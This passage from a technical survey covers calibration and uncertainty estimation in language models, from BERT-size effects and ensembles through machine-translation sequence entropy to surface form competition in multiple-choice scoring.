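BERT and RoBERTa have about the same number of parameters, so comparing them cannot show how size affects calibration. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) uses BERT models that differ in the number of layers and units per layer, ranging from 4 million parameters to BERT-base. It also includes ALBERT, which has as many layers and units as BERT-base but only 12 million parameters, because its layers share them.

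The table shows models trained on SNLI. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ECE on SNLI | Accuracy on MNLI | ECE on MNLI | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 128 units | 2.6 | 47.7 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 layers, 512 units | 4.5 | 63.1 | 15.4 | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| ALBERT | 0.9 | 67.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| BERT-base | 2.7 | 69.9 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |

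On the familiar data, model size made no consistent difference to calibration. The smallest model was better calibrated than BERT-base when classifying film reviews (4.5% against 8.1%) but worse on Quora questions (3.1% against 1.5%). On the shifted data, the larger models were clearly better calibrated.

This advantage seems to come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the calibration error on MNLI was all overconfidence, the smallest model had an average confidence of about 67% and BERT-base about 77%. The smallest model's confidence was lower, but its accuracy was lower by even more, so the gap between the two was wider. ALBERT's results fit this explanation. It has about a ninth as many parameters as BERT-base, but was nearly as accurate and nearly as well calibrated on MNLI. The differences were much smaller when the models were trained on Quora and tested on tweets,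 where all six had an accuracy of 86% or 87% and an ECE between 7.6% and 10.0%.

### Dropout and ensembles on pretrained models

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, compared temperature scaling with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, which neither of the previous two studies tried. They tested 120 combinations of model, size, training loss and uncertainty method. They used five pretrained encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each in a base version of 109 to 140 million parameters and a large version of about 340 million. The three tasks were sentiment (film reviews, then restaurant reviews), sentence relations (MNLI, then SNLI) and sentence endings (SWAG, then HellaSWAG).

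Temperature scaling lowered the ECE most, followed by dropout with ten passes and then ensembles of five. A fourth method, which treats only the weights of the final layers as uncertain and averages 50 passes through them, made calibration worse. Temperature scaling also ranked first in Hossain and colleagues' later results on BERT.

The ensembles' poor results are more surprising, because ensembles had done well in earlier work on networks trained from scratch. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the members were too similar. All five started from the same pretrained weights, unlike the networks in the original method, and differed only in how they learned the final task, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The ensembles still improved accuracy.

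Xiao and colleagues confirmed Dan and Roth's pattern for all five encoders. The large versions were usually slightly worse calibrated on familiar data and better calibrated on shifted data. The exception was SWAG, where the large versions were much better calibrated even on familiar questions.

They also compared five training losses on BERT-base and recommended focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty, −log p, by a factor that shrinks as p, the probability given to the correct answer, grows. This factor is usually (1 − p)^γ, and they set γ to 3 for most predictions. At p = 0.9, this lowers the penalty from 0.105 to about 0.0001, so raising p further barely reduces it. Focal loss was competitive on both familiar and shifted data, while label smoothing again did relatively better on shifted data.

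Their recommendation of ELECTRA rests partly on the reversed pair proportion, a measure of ranking. This is the share of all possible pairs of predictions in which a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one. The measure also depends on accuracy. If two models both have an AUROC of 0.8, the proportion is 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.018 for one with 90% accuracy and 0.7 · 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.042 for one with 70%. ELECTRA also made the fewest errors, so its low proportion does not by itself show that its confidence ranked answers better.

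### Scoring candidate answers with text generators

An encoder such as BERT has a final layer that gives one score per label, while a text generator gives only a probability for each possible next token. Jiang and colleagues studied three generators, T5, BART and GPT-2. Most of their experiments used UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets.

The generators did not write the answers in these experiments. For a multiple-choice question, the model received the question with all its options, and the program computed the sequence probability P(y | X) of each option y given this input X. The option with the highest probability was the answer, and its confidence was the normalized probability

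P_N(y | X) = P(y | X) / Σ P(y′ | X), with the sum running over the candidate list.

For extractive questions, the program first had to build a list of candidate answers. It computed the probability of every possible first token of the answer and kept the ten most probable that occur in the passage. It then scored every span in the passage that starts with one of these tokens, up to a length of about 20 tokens, and kept the five most probable spans as candidates. If each of the ten tokens occurs once, the program scores at most about 200 spans, compared with the 5,050 in a passage of 100 tokens.

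In an earlier version of the paper, from 2020, Jiang and colleagues built the extractive lists differently. They had the model generate several likely answers, then added the correct one if it was missing. A system in real use could not do this because it would not already know the correct answer. The published method does not need the correct answer, but its five spans may all be wrong.

The uncorrected generators could be very overconfident. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a normalized probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. After further training, it gave "photosynthesis" 0.83 and "respiration" 0.14.

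### Training on the candidate list

That further training used one of two losses. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct answer relative to every other string the model could write. Both new losses instead compare it only with the other candidates. In the published version, each candidate's score s(y) is the logarithm of its sequence probability. The softmax loss is

L = −log( exp(s(y*)) / Σ exp(s(y′)) ),

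where y* is the correct answer. Since exp(s(y)) is simply P(y | X), this equals −log P_N(y* | X), the usual classification penalty applied to the normalized probability.

The margin loss adds up a penalty over the wrong candidates:

L = Σ max(0, τ + s(y′) − s(y*)).

A wrong candidate adds nothing to the loss once the correct answer scores at least τ higher. Suppose τ is 1, the correct answer scores −1.0, and two wrong ones score −1.5 and −4.0. The first wrong candidate adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. As with label smoothing, the loss does not keep falling as the gap between correct and wrong answers grows.

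Jiang and colleagues also tried four methods that leave the model as it is:

- Temperature scaling used the logarithms of the sequence probabilities as scores.
- A set of decision trees predicted whether a candidate was right. Its features were the normalized probability, the entropy over the list, how predictable the model found the input, and the lengths of the input and output. Dong and colleagues had used a similar model for semantic parsing.
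- Paraphrasing added up the probabilities of several wordings of each candidate.
- Input augmentation retrieved a related Wikipedia article and added its opening sentences to the question.

These methods were fitted on some datasets and tested on others. For UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters, the best combination reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions from 0.095 to 0.044, while accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.748. On extractive questions, the best ECE was 0.103, down from 0.114 before correction.

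The 2020 version of the paper gives a breakdown with slightly different totals. "Harder questions" refers to a separate set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The methods in the last five rows start from the model with margin training.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, harder questions | ECE, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, unchanged | 0.769 | 0.095 | 0.437 | 0.222 |
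| Margin training | 0.770 | 0.088 | 0.437 | 0.207 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.770 | 0.065 | 0.437 | 0.071 |
| Decision trees | 0.769 | 0.063 | 0.435 | 0.107 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.776 | 0.074 | 0.439 | 0.180 |
| Input augmentation | 0.751 | 0.084 | 0.438 | 0.185 |
| All except decision trees | 0.756 | 0.051 | 0.442 | 0.070 |

On the harder questions, temperature scaling alone did nearly as well as the full combination. The added Wikipedia text caused the drop in accuracy on the other questions. Margin training contributed little. With the largest UnifiedQA model (11 billion parameters), both new loss functions made the ECE worse, raising it from 0.067 for the unchanged model to 0.076 and 0.087.

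As is usual with temperature scaling, the fitted temperature did not suit new data. The combined method used a temperature of 2.58, fitted on the training datasets, but 1.79 would have suited the test datasets, so the model's high confidences became too low. For a question with two candidates at 0.95 and 0.05, a temperature of 2.58 gives the first a confidence of 0.76, while 1.79 gives it 0.84.

These ECE values are not comparable with those for BERT and RoBERTa, because Jiang and colleagues counted every candidate as a prediction, not only the one the model chose. Suppose a model always gives one of four options a confidence of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and its first choice is right 77% of the time. Counting only the chosen options, the ECE is 0.97 − 0.77 = 0.20. Counting all four, a quarter of the predictions have a gap of 0.20, and the other three quarters have a confidence of 0.01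 but are right 7.7% of the time, a gap of about 0.067. The weighted average is 0.10, half the figure for the same model when only chosen options count, so an ECE of 0.095 at 77% accuracy is less reassuring than it seems.

### Confidence that holds only within the list

As the earlier example of "1879" and "1880" showed, normalized probabilities only compare the candidates with each other. If four candidates have sequence probabilities of 0.006, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.001, the first has a normalized probability of 0.6, although the whole list holds only 1% of the model's probability. The original probability is the product of these two numbers:

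P(y | X) = P_N(y | X) · P(list | X), or 0.006 = 0.6 · 0.01.

Sequence probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 would give the same normalized values, even though the list would then hold all of the model's probability. Temperature scaling also depends only on the ratios between candidates, so it gives the same confidences in both cases. With a temperature of 2, the first candidate's confidence is 0.42 in each. Making every candidate a hundred times less probable also leaves the softmax and margin losses unchanged.

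This is not a problem for multiple choice. The list always includes the correct answer, so confidence only needs to reflect how likely each candidate is compared with the others. It matters more for extractive questions, where all five spans may be wrong and at least one will still have a confidence of 0.2 or more.

The total probability a model assigns to the list does not by itself show how likely the list is to contain the correct answer. A total of 1%, for example, does not mean a 1% chance, because the remaining 99% may include the same answers in other words, an option's letter instead of its text, or a full sentence containing the answer. Interpreting the total requires knowing which of these strings mean the same thing.

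This may partly explain why the gains on extractive questions were so small in the published version. In the 2020 version, where the correct answer was always on the list, decision trees reduced the ECE on extractive questions from 0.136 to 0.070. The two versions differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation, that spans chosen by the model are harder to distinguish than options written by people. The average entropy over the candidates was 0.40 for extractive questions and 0.13 for multiple choice.

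### Adding up paraphrases

The paraphrasing method deals with one part of this problem, the probability that a model gives to other wordings of a candidate. The program translated each candidate into German and back, keeping ten translations at each step. This produced 100 paraphrases with many duplicates, and the five most frequent were kept. Their probabilities were added up, and the totals normalized over the list:

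P(y | X) = Σ P(q | X), with the sum running over the paraphrases q of y.

In the paper's example, someone has practiced for months for a driving exam, and the model must choose whether "excited", "careless" or "devoted" best describes them. Suppose the model assigns these words sequence probabilities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. "Excited" then has the highest normalized probability, 0.60. If the model also assigns 0.01 to "thrilled", 0.01 to "reckless" and 0.10 to "dedicated", adding each synonym's probability to that of its option gives totals of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.12. "Devoted" then has the highest normalized probability, 0.55.

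Those numbers are invented because the printed ones cannot be used in the formula. Jiang and colleagues list 0.04 for "devoted", 0.94 for "dedicated", 0.11 for "commitment" and 0.39 for "dedication". These sum to 1.48, but a model's probabilities for different complete answers to the same input can sum to at most 1. Perhaps each wording replaced "devoted" in turn and was normalized against the other two options, but Jiang and colleagues do not specify this. The example still shows that rewording an answer can greatly change the model's confidence.

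Paraphrasing reduced the ECE on multiple-choice questions from 0.088 to 0.074 in the 2020 version, and more paraphrases helped up to about ten. On extractive questions, it raised the ECE from 0.136 to 0.139 and lowered accuracy from 0.457 to 0.432. One reason may be that overlapping spans, such as "public official" and "public officials", have nearly the same paraphrases, so adding these up would give the spans similar totals and would not help choose between them.

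The method anticipates semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, but it still needs a list of candidates to paraphrase. Jiang and colleagues had left out free-form datasets, explaining in a footnote that "we found it hard to evaluate the correctness of generated outputs". The instructions for their released code, *lm calibration*, cover training the model, scoring given candidates and computing the ECE from those scores, but likewise include no step in which the model writes an answer.

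The study's results concern choices from a list, but later papers sometimes cite it in a way that suggests otherwise. For example, *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) lists it as work on "generative QA", which is accurate only in that the models can generate text.

### A low error that separates nothing

Si and colleagues also question whether a low ECE is worth aiming for. They used a system trained on Natural Questions that retrieves ten Wikipedia passages for each question and takes the ten best spans from each passage, which gives 100 candidate answers. On new questions from the same dataset, it was right 33% of the time and had an ECE of 27.1%, which temperature scaling reduced to 4.0%.

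On HotpotQA, where accuracy was about 25%, temperature scaling moved all the confidences into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed throughout. This brought the confidences closer to the overall accuracy, which lowers the ECE, but a user still could not tell which answers to trust. The ECE hides this problem because it averages within bins, where underconfidence on right answers cancels overconfidence on wrong ones.

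In the earlier five-answer example, giving every answer the same confidence produced a perfect ECE. Si and colleagues tried this on real questions, setting the confidence to the system's accuracy on a separate set. On Natural Questions, the ECE was 2.0%, lower than with any real method they tried.

The same objection applies to the earlier results. Desai and Durrett report accuracy and ECE, but not how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The label-smoothed RoBERTa could therefore have reached an ECE of 2.14% on HellaSWAG by giving most answers a confidence close to its overall accuracy, without any improvement in that separation.

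As an alternative, Si and colleagues propose the macro-average calibration error (MacroCE). It uses no bins. It takes the average of 1 − confidence over the right answers and the average confidence over the wrong ones, and gives the two equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ · [(1 − m₊) + m₋] = ½ · [1 − (m₊ − m₋)],

where m₊ and m₋ are the average confidences of right and wrong answers. The second form shows that only the difference between the averages matters. If every answer has the same confidence, the difference is zero and MacroCE is 50%, whatever that confidence is.

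They also propose ConsCal, which compares the answers of five versions of the model saved at different points in training. If enough of them agree with the final answer, the confidence is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In one example, the system was asked who sang a song in the film *Pulp Fiction*. It first correctly chose the band Urge Overkill, but later switched to Neil Diamond, the original singer. Its uncorrected confidence in the wrong answer was 0.93, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.58 and ConsCal to 0.

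To find out which confidence scores help people, Si and colleagues showed 100 questions and the system's answers to 20 participants, who judged whether each answer was right. Five participants saw no scores, and each of the others saw one of three kinds. The last column gives the F1 of their judgments, which combines the share of their accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers they accepted.

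| Confidence score | ECE | MacroCE | F1 of human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None shown | – | – | 0.46 |
| Uncorrected | 30.4% | 44.5% | 0.48 |
| Same value for every answer | 2.0% | 50.0% | not tested |
| Temperature scaling | 4.7% | 42.5% | 0.54 |
| ConsCal | 33.1% | 31.7% | 0.58 |

ConsCal had the worst ECE in the table but helped people most. Agreement between models seems to account for most of its advantage in MacroCE. When Si and colleagues used five separately trained models instead of five checkpoints from one model's training, MacroCE was 32.2%, almost as low as with the checkpoints. This method resembles a deep ensemble, but it counts matching answers instead of averaging probabilities.

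MacroCE has a serious fault of its own, since it rewards extreme confidence scores even when they are unjustified. Suppose a system is right 35% of the time overall, and one of its answers has a 40% chance of being right. Raising the confidence of that answer lowers the expected error on right answers in proportion to 0.40 / 0.35 and raises the expected error on wrong answers in proportion to 0.60 / 0.65. The decrease is larger than the increase, so the best confidence to report is 1. In general, MacroCE is lowest when a system reports 1 for every answer that is more likely to be right than its average answer, and 0 for all the others. Si and colleagues accept that some applications need intermediate values.

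The human study also gives some support to temperature scaling. The method changed MacroCE by only two points, but participants who saw its scores had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.48 for those who saw uncorrected scores. With five people in each group, the difference is uncertain. Participants may have done better because they read a confidence of 0.9 as a strong recommendation and were misled less often when the system stopped giving such scores to answers that were usually wrong.

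## Uncertainty over whole sequences in machine translation, 2018 to 2021

Machine translation and speech recognition systems have to write their output token by token, so researchers could not give them a list of candidate answers. From 2018, several groups therefore tried to measure uncertainty over complete outputs. Translation has the same difficulty as free-form question answering, because one input has many acceptable outputs.

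### Many correct translations of one sentence

In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) studied models that translate English into French and German. In the French training data, the sentence "The President cut off the speaker" appears almost 800 times, with 36 different translations. A model that fits this data well has to divide its probability among these translations, so a low probability for any one of them doesn't mean that it is probably wrong.

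For most sentences, the probability is spread over too many strings to list. Ott and colleagues sampled 10,000 translations of each test sentence from the French model, and together these held only 24.9% of its probability. They also used beam search, which builds outputs from left to right and keeps only the k most probable partial outputs at each step. The resulting translations held 14.6% of the probability with k = 5 and 22.4% with k = 200.

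The model was nevertheless well calibrated in one sense. Ott and colleagues added up the probabilities of the 200 translations for each sentence, and these totals closely matched how often the human reference translation was among the 200. But this test counts only the translator's exact wording, and a translation can be correct without matching it. In another test, ten people translated each of 500 sentences. The five translations from a narrow beam accounted for only 4.7% of the model's probability on average, yet most were close to something a person had written. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two translations share, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their average BLEU against the nearest human version was 65.7.

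Valid alternatives explain only part of the spread. Two human translations of the same sentence into French had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model had 28.6. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. The model therefore gave too much probability to outputs unlike what people write.

A high sequence probability could also be misleading. In 1% to 2% of the training pairs, the supposed translation was mostly a copy of the English sentence. The French model gave a low probability to starting a copy, but after about three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue copying. A wide beam keeps the unlikely start long enough to reach those near-certain tokens. When Ott and colleagues replaced 1% of the translations in a clean German training set with copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. A copy can have a higher probability than any single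 correct translation because it has only one wording, while the probability of a correct translation is divided among many.

### Calibration one token at a time

Each token in a translation comes from a closed list, the vocabulary, although the whole translation does not. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, measured calibration for individual tokens. At each position, they gave the model the preceding tokens of the reference translation and compared its probabilities with the next reference token. Their version of the expected calibration error (ECE) counts every token in the vocabulary, weighted by its probability, instead of only the most probable one.

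Across six models, the ECE ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%. Five models were overconfident. The sixth, a Transformer (the type of network that BERT and T5 also use), was slightly underconfident, probably because its developers had trained it with label smoothing. The probabilities for the end-of-sentence marker were especially badly calibrated. When one English-German model gave this marker a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, the reference translation ended there only 60% of the time.

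In translation, poor calibration can change the output as well as the confidence. In an example from Kumar and Sarawagi, the correct translation is "That's awesome". For the first token, the model gives "That's" a probability of 0.6 and "It's" 0.4. For the second, it gives "awesome" 0.6 after "That's" and "ok" 0.91 after "It's". "It's ok" therefore has the higher sequence probability, 0.364 against 0.360. If the first two probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, "That's awesome" would have had the higher sequence probability, 0.42 against 0.27, although "That's" is the more probable first token in both cases.

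Temperature scaling can therefore change a translation, whereas it never changes a classifier's answer. With a single fitted temperature, BLEU fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points for five of the six models. The ECE improved for the five overconfident models but rose from 2.9% to 5.4% for the Transformer. Kumar and Sarawagi instead varied the temperature with the token's probability and with how widely the model spread its attention over the source words. They also lowered the probability of the end marker when the model had not yet covered much of the source sentence. Together, these changes reduced the ECE to between 1.7% and 3.5% and raised BLEU by up to 0.4 points.

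Ott and colleagues had found good calibration at the token level, and their disagreement with these results comes at least partly from the choice of models. When Kumar and Sarawagi measured an English-French model from the toolkit that Ott and colleagues had used, they also found it well calibrated.

Calibrated token probabilities do not give a usable confidence for the whole translation. To get one, Kumar and Sarawagi sampled 100 translations from the model and averaged the BLEU of the chosen translation against each of them. If the samples are distributed like human translations, this average predicts the chosen translation's BLEU against a real reference. For English-Vietnamese, recalibrating the token probabilities reduced the average prediction error from 7.3 to 0.9 points. The method failed on the Transformer, whose 100 samples were nearly identical.

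### Entropy over complete outputs

Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended the ensemble measures from classification to sequences. At any one position, the members of an ensemble each give a distribution over the vocabulary, so the earlier split of entropy into average member entropy and disagreement applies unchanged. These token-level measures can indicate which word is doubtful. A sequence-level measure has to cover every complete output y:

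H(Y | x) = −Σ P(y | x) · log P(y | x).

There are far too many outputs to add up, but the chain rule of entropy rewrites the sum as a series of token entropies:

H(Y | x) = Σₜ E[H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)].

The expectation E averages over the possible tokens before position t. Suppose an output can start with either of two tokens, each with probability 0.5. One has only one possible continuation, and the other has two equally likely ones. The entropy is 0.69 for the first token plus 0.35 for the continuation (the average of 0 and 0.69), or 1.04 in total. The entropy calculated directly from the probabilities of the three complete outputs, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, is also 1.04.

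In practice, a program samples some outputs, adds up the token entropies along each and averages the sums. It could also average −log P(y) over the samples, which approaches the same value but with more noise. For a one-token output with two options at 0.9 and 0.1, the token entropy is 0.33 whatever the sample, while −log P(y) is 0.11 with probability 0.9 and 2.30 with probability 0.1.

Sampling many outputs is slow, so Malinin and Gales also used the translations that beam search had already found, weighting each by its share of their total probability. For example, translations with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Jiang and colleagues weighted candidate answers in the same way. Here the model generates the candidates through beam search, and the weights again ignore all the probability outside the candidate set, which is 90% in this example.

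### Correcting for length

Long outputs have lower sequence probabilities simply because they multiply more numbers together. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04, although the model is equally sure of every token. Length normalization corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them:

score = (1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x),

where T is the number of tokens. Both outputs then have a score of −0.105, which corresponds to 0.9 per token. Malinin and Gales similarly divide their entropies by length.

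The normalized score is no longer the logarithm of a probability over complete outputs, and padding an answer can raise its score. Suppose a model gives "1879" a probability of 0.60, and gives the four tokens of "in the year 1879" probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.98. The longer answer has a sequence probability of 0.27, but its normalized score is higher, equivalent to 0.72 per token against 0.60, because three high-probability tokens offset the low probability of the first.

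Averaging can also hide serious errors. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared two translations from Estonian that professional translators had scored at 62 and 1 out of 100. Their normalized log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the worse translation had a slightly higher log-probability. The model had assigned very high probabilities to its common function words and low ones to the words that carry the meaning.

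### Two ways to combine an ensemble

With a single prediction, as in ordinary classification, there is only one natural way to average an ensemble's probabilities. For a sequence, the average can come before or after the tokens are multiplied together. One method averages the members' probabilities for the complete output:

P(y | x) = (1/M) · Σₘ Πₜ pₘ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

The other averages at each token and then multiplies:

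P(y | x) = Πₜ (1/M) · Σₘ pₘ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

Suppose one member gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. Their sequence probabilities are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. Averaging token by token instead gives 0.5 for each token, so the sequence probability is 0.25.

The results differ because sequence averaging assumes that one member's probabilities hold for the whole output. Once the first token is known, the member that gave it 0.9 has nine times the weight of the other. The second token then has a probability of 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, so the sequence has a probability of 0.5 · 0.82 = 0.41. Token averaging weights the members equally at every step, which can produce odd results when they disagree about different tokens. If one member gives 0.9 and then 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and then 0.9, both have a sequence probability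 of 0.09, but token averaging still gives 0.25.

Sequence averaging therefore follows more directly from the Bayesian idea of uncertain but fixed weights, but token averaging is more convenient for generating text because the ensemble can choose each new token from one combined distribution. Malinin and Gales found that token averaging also gave slightly better translations and transcripts and more robust uncertainty estimates, though they could not explain why.

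They introduced a further measure of disagreement called reverse mutual information. For an output y, it compares the logarithm of the ensemble's probability with the average of the members' logarithms:

log P(y | x) − (1/M) · Σₘ log Pₘ(y | x),

and then averages this difference over outputs drawn from the ensemble. In the first example above, with token averaging, the ensemble's logarithm is −1.39 and the members' average is −2.41, so this output contributes 1.02. If the members all agree, the measure is zero. It is convenient for sequences because every member only has to score the same set of outputs.

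### Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales tested these measures on two translation datasets, WMT'14 English-French and WMT'17 English-German, and on LibriSpeech, a speech recognition dataset of audiobook recordings. Measures of total uncertainty identified poor outputs better than measures of disagreement between ensemble members did, which makes sense because an output can be wrong for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Errors were easier to detect in speech recognition than in translation. A recording normally has one correct transcript, but a good translation can differ from its reference, so the translation test partly penalized measures for assigning low uncertainty to good translations.

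The other test was whether uncertainty could separate familiar inputs from out-of-domain ones. For translation, the out-of-domain inputs included speech transcripts, sentences with shuffled tokens and sentences in the wrong language. Measures of disagreement were especially useful for translation, and reverse mutual information was the most informative of them. A translation model can be quite uncertain about a familiar sentence just because the sentence has many possible translations, so total uncertainty is a poor sign of unfamiliarity.

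The two tests favored different measures. Kamath and colleagues had similarly found that recognizing an unfamiliar question differs from predicting a wrong answer.

### Word overlap between several translations

Fomicheva and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout in two ways. In the first, they kept the model's translation fixed and averaged its length-normalized log-probability over 30 dropout passes. In the second, they let each pass write its own translation and measured how similar the results were:

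lexical similarity = average of sim(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of translations.

With 30 translations there are 435 pairs. The similarity measure was Meteor, which counts overlapping words and can also match word stems and synonyms.

In one example, the model translated an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". The dropout passes produced a "silver bullet", a "carpenter" and a "chicken's gavel". For a sentence the model translated well, the passes differed only in details such as "split" or "gap".

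The researchers collected Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, and at least three professional translators scored each translation from 0 to 100. Comparing confidence with these scores avoids penalizing a good translation for differing from a single reference. The table shows the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. Low dropout variance counts as high confidence.

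| Confidence score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| The same, averaged over dropout passes | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Dropout variance | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
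| Lexical similarity | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |
| Model trained on human scores | 0.473 | 0.546 | 0.635 | 0.763 | 0.273 | 0.371 |

Lexical similarity did best on the two language pairs with the least training data, where it beat a BERT-based model trained on 7,000 human-scored translations. The dropout average was better than lexical similarity on three of the other four pairs, by clear or modest margins, and nearly equal on Chinese. The figures for German were low partly because the German translations had an average score of 85, so there were few bad ones to find.

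Dropout variance predicted translation quality poorly, just as it had done badly for passage spans. Fomicheva and colleagues' explanation is that variance ignores how high the probabilities are, which also seemed the likely reason for spans. A score can still help to choose training data without predicting translation quality well. Variance had been among the best measures in *Improving Back-Translation with Uncertainty-based Confidence Estimation* (2019), which used dropout to reduce the influence of bad machine-made sentence pairs in training.

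In a smaller comparison on 400 Estonian sentences, the correlation was 0.538 for an ensemble of four models, 0.526 for dropout averaging and 0.482 for a single model. The ensemble also raised the translations' average human score from 58.9 to 61.2. Longer training left translation quality stable but weakened the link between probability and quality, much as Guo and colleagues had observed in image classifiers.

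Dropout also made the model's confidence more sensitive to unfamiliar text. For familiar and unfamiliar Estonian sentences, the ordinary normalized log-probabilities were almost equal, at −0.440 and −0.445. Averaged over dropout passes, they were −0.592 and −0.685.

*Wat zei je?* (2020) uses a similar measure, BLEUVar, to detect Dutch sentences given to a model trained on German. BLEUVar adds up (1 − BLEU)² over all pairs of dropout translations, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, so more disagreement gives a higher value. The translations were identical or differed subtly on German input, but could be very inconsistent on unfamiliar input.

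### Different strings, same meaning

As in classification, averaging several predictions improved confidence estimates, and disagreement between them helped to identify unfamiliar inputs. But the entropy and mutual information of Malinin and Gales count every distinct string as a separate outcome. If a model spread its probability evenly over the 36 translations of "The President cut off the speaker", the entropy would be log 36, or 3.58. If it split its probability evenly between two translations with opposite meanings, the entropy would be only 0.69. The first case would score as far more uncertain, even if all 36 translations were correct.

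Lexical similarity reduces this problem, because translations that share most of their words count as nearly the same. But two good paraphrases may share few words, while changing "Lake Tanganyika" to "Lake Victoria" makes a sentence false but leaves most of its words the same. In question answering, the whole answer may be such a name. Later researchers used both entropy and lexical similarity as baselines for free-form answers.

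The other obstacle was computation. An ensemble has to run several complete translation models for every token. Lexical similarity requires generating 30 extra translations, although Fomicheva and colleagues saw little improvement beyond ten passes. Averaging the probability over dropout passes takes less computation, because each pass only scores an existing translation.

Distillation can reduce the computation an ensemble requires by training a single network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. Ordinary distillation copies only the average prediction, so it loses the disagreement between members. Ensemble distribution distillation also trains the network to reproduce how the members' predictions vary. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) applies this approach to models that generate sequences.

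Other researchers looked for signals that required less computation than an ensemble. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) developed a lightweight detector of unfamiliar inputs for summarization and translation. They also used it for selective generation, the counterpart of selective prediction, to withhold outputs that were likely to be poor.

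Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, compared ensembles with methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data. Their most reliable method represents each input by the model's internal values h, averaged over its tokens, and computes

distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where μ is the average of h over the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how its components vary together. If the components are independent, each contributes the square of its distance from the average in standard deviations. A component two standard deviations away contributes 4, and one three away contributes 9. The method needs one model and adds little computation.

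On translation, summarization and question answering, this distance usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than ensembles did. When the English-German model received French sentences, most ensemble measures did worse than chance because the model was more confident on French than on English. The copying that Ott and colleagues described may plausibly explain this, since a model that has started to copy its input is almost certain of each further token. For question answering, Vazhentsev and colleagues used T5, which generates its answers as text. Ensembles again failed when the questions switched from English to Russian, while the distance measure worked well.

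This distance depends on the question and not on the answer, so it is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested only whether it detects unfamiliar inputs, and left its use for selective prediction to future work.

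## Why free-form answers do not fit the classification methods, 2021 to 2026

Machine translation researchers had already met most of the obstacles: one input has many correct outputs, long outputs have low probabilities, and nobody can list every possible output. Question answering has the same problems when a model writes its own answers, and someone also has to decide whether each answer is right. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers working with large language models described these problems more precisely and proposed semantic entropy, a measure that deals mainly with differences in wording.

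### One meaning, many strings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found the wording problem even in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, so much of it goes to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are good answers but not options. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so "puddle" may score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. In another example, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but the order reverses if "USA" is written as "U.S. of A.".

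Dividing by the total for the list, as Jiang and colleagues did, does not help here, because it leaves the order of the options unchanged. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability by how likely the phrase was to begin with:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | generic prompt),

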